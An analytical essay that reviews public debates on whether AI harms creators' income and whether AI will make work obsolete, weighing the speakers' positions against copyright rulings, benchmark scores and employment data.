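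A study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy is much gloomier. According to Wendel, it estimates that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues, up to €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. CISAC represents the creators whose potential losses it forecasts, and Deezer was among the companies that took part in the study. For pro rata streaming alone to cause a loss of that size, AI's share of genuine listening would have to grow about fiftyfold from Deezer's level. That could still happen on services that promote AI music, but Deezer's figures for 2026 show no sign of it.

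### Payment for training

Taplin's other complaint was that AI companies train their models on artists' work without paying for it. His first example was the photo agency Getty Images, which was suing Stability AI over 12 million photographs. Stability's defence was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Taplin accepted that a lecturer may show students a film clip under that rule, but thought it was nonsense to say that Stability was "educating" a model that would then compete with the photographers.

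Fiebrink also wanted artists to be able to opt out, or to be paid if they opted in. Donvan played a fake song in the voice of the rapper Drake, which Fiebrink called unethical and possibly illegal. As an alternative, she pointed to the singer Grimes, who lets other people use a model of her voice for a share of the royalties.

Jason Scott, an archivist at the Internet Archive, suspected that if artists gained a right to control what a machine may learn from, only the largest owners would be able to enforce it. Getty had just released an image generator trained on pictures it had supposedly paid for, and Scott doubted that the photographers had known about the plan. Taplin replied that artists should be compensated and that he expected the matter to "get worked out in the next two years". He didn't say how the money would reach photographers instead of staying with a company like Getty.

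The two years have passed, and the courts have mostly ruled the other way. Federal courts were treating the training of language models on books as fair use as of July 2026, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. In the largest payment to authors, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. The judge in that case had already ruled that the training itself was lawful.

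A group of authors who sued Meta lost in June 2025 because they had brought no good evidence that the model damaged the market for their books. But the judge thought other authors might win if they could show that AI was flooding the market with competing work, which left room for Taplin's argument. That could be hard to prove, since Deezer's figures show that a flood of AI uploads has so far drawn very little of the listening.

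### The session in Riyadh

Open to Debate returned to the subject in October 2024 at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh, and released the recording on 6 December. The session was called "Will AI-Generated Entertainment Replace Human Creativity?" and used the looser "Unresolved" format. Open to Debate (2024) names four speakers:

- Tom Graham, chief executive of Metaphysic AI, which makes AI likenesses of actors
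- Claude Grunitzky, chief executive of The Equity Alliance, an investment firm
- Robert Simonds, founder of the film company STX Entertainment
- Yat Siu, co-founder of Animoca Brands, a games and digital-assets company

All four appeared as heads of companies, so the panel included nobody in the position of Taplin's extras or photographers. There seems to be no published transcript, and the announcements don't include what each man argued. They list Donvan, Open to Debate's chief executive Clea Conner and the journalist Edie Lush as moderators of the Riyadh debates, but not which of them led this one.

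Open to Debate doesn't appear to have published an audience result for either debate. The page for the Taplin and Fiebrink debate has a panel for vote changes, but every figure in it is 0 per cent, including the shares of people who changed sides and who didn't. Real results would add up to 100 per cent, so the panel is an empty template rather than a record of a tie.

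## Whether AI will make work obsolete

On 25 February 2026 Donvan moderated a live debate on the question "Will AI Make Work Obsolete?" at the Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center in Washington. Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, and Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, argued that it will. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who chairs the Economic Security Project, and Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, argued that it won't.

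The brief summary in Open to Debate's *Debate on Artificial Intelligence and Workforce With Chris Hughes and Andrew Yang* lists three topics from the debate: AI in education, self-driving cars and the unemployment rate. It doesn't include Donvan's questions or the speakers' exchanges. But all four speakers have set out related views elsewhere, Yang and Johnson on the day of the debate, though they may have argued differently on stage.

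### What "obsolete" could mean

According to Open to Debate's announcement, *Andrew Yang and Chris Hughes Debate*, the yes side foresees AI so productive that nearly every job is at risk, while the no side argues that AI helps people do their jobs and that work will "change and improve, not disappear".

AI could cause mass unemployment without making work obsolete, so answering no to Donvan's question does not rule out severe job losses. In the worst year of the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job, but work was not obsolete.

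The announcement supports the no side by pointing out that people have often feared machines would end work, and so far machines haven't. It also says that individuals have a powerful drive to work, but this is a poor argument, because wanting a job doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay you.

For the yes side, Open to Debate cited Goldman Sachs as estimating that AI could eliminate about 25 per cent of the global labour market. Goldman's well-known 2023 estimate was that generative AI could do up to a quarter of current work in the United States and Europe. Its economists expected AI to take over part of most affected jobs and leave people doing the rest, so the estimate does not mean that a quarter of jobs would disappear.

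### Replacing a worker and helping one

AI replaces a worker when it does a task that an employer used to pay a person to do. It assists a worker, or "augments" one, as economists say, when the person still does the task but gets more done. The effect of either on jobs depends on how much customers want to buy, although people often assume that replacement destroys jobs and assistance saves them. The number of people an employer needs is the amount of work left for people divided by the amount each person can do.

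Take an imaginary support centre where 100 people each answer 50 queries a day.

| | Queries a day | Answered by AI alone | Answered per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| AI assists, same demand | 5,000 | 0 | 75 | 67 |
| AI assists, demand up by half | 7,500 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| AI replaces, same demand | 5,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |

If the number of queries stays the same, AI assistance alone eliminates a third of the staff's jobs. To keep everyone employed, demand has to grow as fast as productivity.

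Technology can also create new kinds of work. David Autor, an MIT economist who often writes with Johnson, made this point on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in June 2026. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as saying that technology "automates, it complements and it creates". New work is the hardest of these effects to forecast because nobody can count jobs that don't exist yet.

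### Why Yang and Johnson said yes

Yang predicted that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs to AI within 12 to 18 months, as *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose* (Fore, 2026) reported on the morning of the debate. He named marketers, coders, designers, lawyers, accountants and call centre workers. He argued that AI can now do in minutes or seconds what a very clever person does.

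Yang expected the damage to spread to people whose jobs AI can't do. Office workers who lost their salaries would stop paying dry cleaners, dog walkers and hairdressers, and personal bankruptcies would rise. This is plausible for a neighbourhood full of offices but less certain for the whole country, because the money employers save on salaries goes to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices, and they will spend some of it. Yang would presumably answer that the gains go to a few people, since he also predicted a more extreme winner-take-all economy.

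His deadline falls between about February and August 2027, so it's too early to say he was wrong. But American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so "millions" of lost jobs would be hard to tell from normal turnover unless somebody could show that AI was the cause. If five million people did lose their jobs to AI, that would be terrible for them, but they would make up about 3 per cent of American workers, and work would be far from obsolete.

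Yang's best-known remedy is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In his presidential campaign he proposed $1,000 a month for every American over 18. A week after the debate he discussed funding this through billionaires' philanthropy, because government action looked unlikely, according to a summary of the Moonshots podcast episode *UBI Before UHI, Solving Job Loss, and the Future of Work* (2026). Paying that amount to about 260 million adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, while Americans give roughly $600 billion a year to charity of every kind. Philanthropists could pay for a trial or for a few towns, but a national scheme would need taxes.

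Johnson's place on the yes side, arguing that AI would make work obsolete, is more surprising. That afternoon, before the evening debate, he was due to discuss how to build "pro-worker AI" with Autor and another MIT economist, Daron Acemoglu, at Brookings' online event *AI + work* (2026). The three had written an essay for the event. An abstract of their work, which the podcast The AI Daily Brief quoted, describes AI that extends human judgement and enables new tasks as "equally transformative and currently underexploited".

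Johnson can hold both views if his yes describes where AI is heading unless somebody changes its direction. That would make it a warning rather than a prediction like Yang's. It would also fit the history in *Power and Progress*, where he and Acemoglu argue that new technology hasn't automatically made ordinary people better off, and that British workers waited decades to gain much from the Industrial Revolution. The no side can fairly say that work survived the Industrial Revolution, but that would have done little for a weaver in 1820. In *Technological Progress, with Simon Johnson*, a Carnegie Council interview about the book, Johnson called for a "human complementary" approach to technology.

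Johnson's remedies aim to steer the technology. In slides for a talk, he suggested that people might agree on public competitions to build useful AI for education and healthcare, safety standards for surveillance at work, and more AI expertise in government (Johnson, 2024). He expected the hardest change to be getting companies to prefer helping workers to replacing them, which he thought would take much wider support. This change matters most to his argument, but companies that can save money by replacing workers would need a reason to make it.

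In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor said he was worried about expertise losing its value, and "not about us running out of jobs per se". People who have spent years learning a specialised job can find other work when they lose it, but it is unlikely to pay as well, and few can retrain for another profession in mid-career. Someone who holds this view would have to vote no in Donvan's debate while sharing many of Yang and Johnson's worries.

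### Why Hughes and Chowdhury said no

Hughes is an unlikely opponent for Yang, because he has campaigned for guaranteed incomes for years. In his 2018 book *Fair Shot* he proposed $500 a month for working adults in households earning less than $50,000, paid for by higher taxes on the rich, and he counted caring for relatives and studying as work. His plan suits the side he took because it tops up the income of people who work, in this broad sense, and so assumes that most people will, whereas Yang's payment would make sense in a world without jobs.

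His 2025 book *Marketcrafters* argues that American governments have repeatedly and deliberately shaped markets to serve public goals. If they can do that for AI, its effect on employment is partly a political choice, and nobody should treat the end of work as inevitable. Johnson thinks much the same. The two seem to disagree more about whether governments and companies will act in time than about how the economy works.

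Chowdhury's background is in testing AI systems rather than economics. She used to lead the Twitter team that studied harm from the company's algorithms, and in 2023 she helped to organise a public event in Las Vegas where thousands of people tried to make chatbots misbehave. She coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" for blaming a machine for decisions that people made. Applied to jobs, it means blaming a chatbot for job losses when a manager decided to buy it and let the staff go.

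That is a useful correction to headlines about AI "taking" jobs, and it helps workers see whom to argue with. It is a weaker reason to expect the jobs to survive, because if every rival has cut its costs by replacing staff, a manager who would rather not may have little choice. Chowdhury has also called for people outside the AI companies to be able to examine systems and get faults fixed. This could protect some jobs, since employers are less likely to replace staff with a system they have seen fail a fair test, but a system that passes would make replacement more likely.

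### The audience's answer

In a poll at the end of the debate, the audience voted no by 62 per cent to 21, according to Politico's *Playbook PM*. The remaining 17 per cent were presumably undecided. The programme usually awards the win to the side that gains more support during the debate, but Politico gave no opening figures and Open to Debate doesn't appear to have published any, so it's unclear which side won. Yang and Johnson may have won even though most of the audience disagreed with them, as Natarajan did in 2019.

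The wording probably helped Hughes and Chowdhury, because "obsolete" is so strong that people could believe everything Yang predicted for 2027 and still vote no. The result shows that most of the audience didn't expect work to end, but the vote didn't measure how many feared for their own jobs.

### What has happened since

Brookings (2026) called assessments of AI's effect on employment so far "neither uniform nor conclusive". Three findings from the autumn of 2026 help explain why, because each covers a different part of the problem.

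The most striking evidence for the yes side is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had already done for money, in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The score is the percentage of projects on which people judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was introduced, or 6 projects out of 240. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

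An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still replace a good deal of labour. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes one. The client checks every attempt, and needs a person to do the project only in the 59 per cent of cases where the attempt isn't good enough. On average, each project then takes just under seven hours of human work instead of ten. Designers and coders, both on Yang's list, have reason to take this seriously.

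But the index consists of self-contained projects with a clear brief, which are among the easiest kinds of work to automate. Most jobs also involve finding out what a client wants, working with colleagues and taking the blame when something goes wrong. The index doesn't measure whether clients will order more designs if they become cheaper. It is good evidence that AI can replace people on a growing range of tasks, but it can't be used to predict how many people will have jobs.

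Call centres are a better place to look for actual job losses. Kuttner (2026), in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, suspects that they will be gone in "a very few years". In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that global call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

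This supports Yang on the direction of change but not on its speed. A fall of 5.3 per cent in a little under three years is about 2 per cent a year, and at that pace it would take more than thirty years to halve the number of jobs. The pace could quicken as the chatbots improve. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the fall, and jobs aren't falling everywhere. *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026 that, according to the Philippine industry association, the country's call centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

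Revelio's most useful finding is that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is close to what Autor expected. It supports Hughes and Chowdhury's view that there will still be work, but also Johnson's doubts about whether workers will be better off.

The no side's best evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (a different Yang) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* This is probably because writing code is only part of producing software. If coding were 36 per cent of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while deciding what to build, testing and reviewing took as long as before,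 the whole job would take 77 per cent of the time, allowing the 30 per cent increase in releases. The real division of labour may be different. People are still needed for the other tasks, at least until AI speeds those up too.

The same study also found that downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, which is less favourable to Hughes and Chowdhury. In the support centre, everyone kept their job only if customer demand grew as much as the staff's capacity. If people don't want much more software than they already have, making programmers faster will reduce the number employed. Downloads are an imperfect measure of demand, though, because a great many programmers work for companies that write software for their own staff and may never offer it for download.
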